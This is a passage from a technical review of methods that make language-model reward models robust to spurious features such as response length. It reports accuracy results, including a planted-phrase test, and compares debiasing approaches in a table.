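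Average accuracy on dialogue rose from 70.6% to 72.3% on data from the same source and from 59.7% to 62.3% on other datasets. In a test with a planted opening phrase, accuracy on data from the same source fell by 1.7 points, compared with 11.4 points for an ordinary reward model and 4.0 points for a competing method that limits information but does not divide the representation.

The training objective does not explain this robustness. If length predicts ratings, the preference loss puts length into the first part, and the adversarial term removes it from the second. A forum model that adds 0.34 for length would satisfy both terms. The theorem by Lin, Tan and colleagues also applies here, because inputs and labels alone cannot show which predictive features are accidental. The information penalty may remove weak features, but a confounded feature can be strong.

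### What each method assumes about the bias

The methods differ in what the developer has to know in advance.

| Method | What the developer supplies | What the method enforces |
|---|---|---|
| RRM (Liu and colleagues) | The prompt each response came from | Off-topic responses lose or tie |
| CROME (Srivastava and colleagues) | A model that can list and edit the qualities that matter | Better versions win, and off-topic pairs tie |
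| Length edits (Kim and colleagues) | Length as the named bias | Content decides when lengths match |
| VoirDire (Shin and Sala) | Surface features to edit | Edits barely move the combined score |
| Invariance penalty (Wang and colleagues) | A named and measured feature | Outputs have similar distributions at every level of the feature |
| Factored representation (*Factored Causal Representation Learning*) | No named bias | The reward uses only one part of the representation |

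None of these methods has to identify the hidden confounder, because none estimates how much a feature affects people's judgements. Most start from a decision about what the reward model should ignore, as does Causal Reward Adjustment, which edits features inside the model. If that decision is right, as it is for a planted phrase, it doesn't matter whether the unwanted correlation came from a confounder, a labelling habit or chance.

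When the feature has a real effect, these methods cannot estimate how large that effect is. A developer who decides that length should not count may have good reasons, such as wanting shorter answers, but should describe this as a choice about what to reward rather than a correction for confounding.
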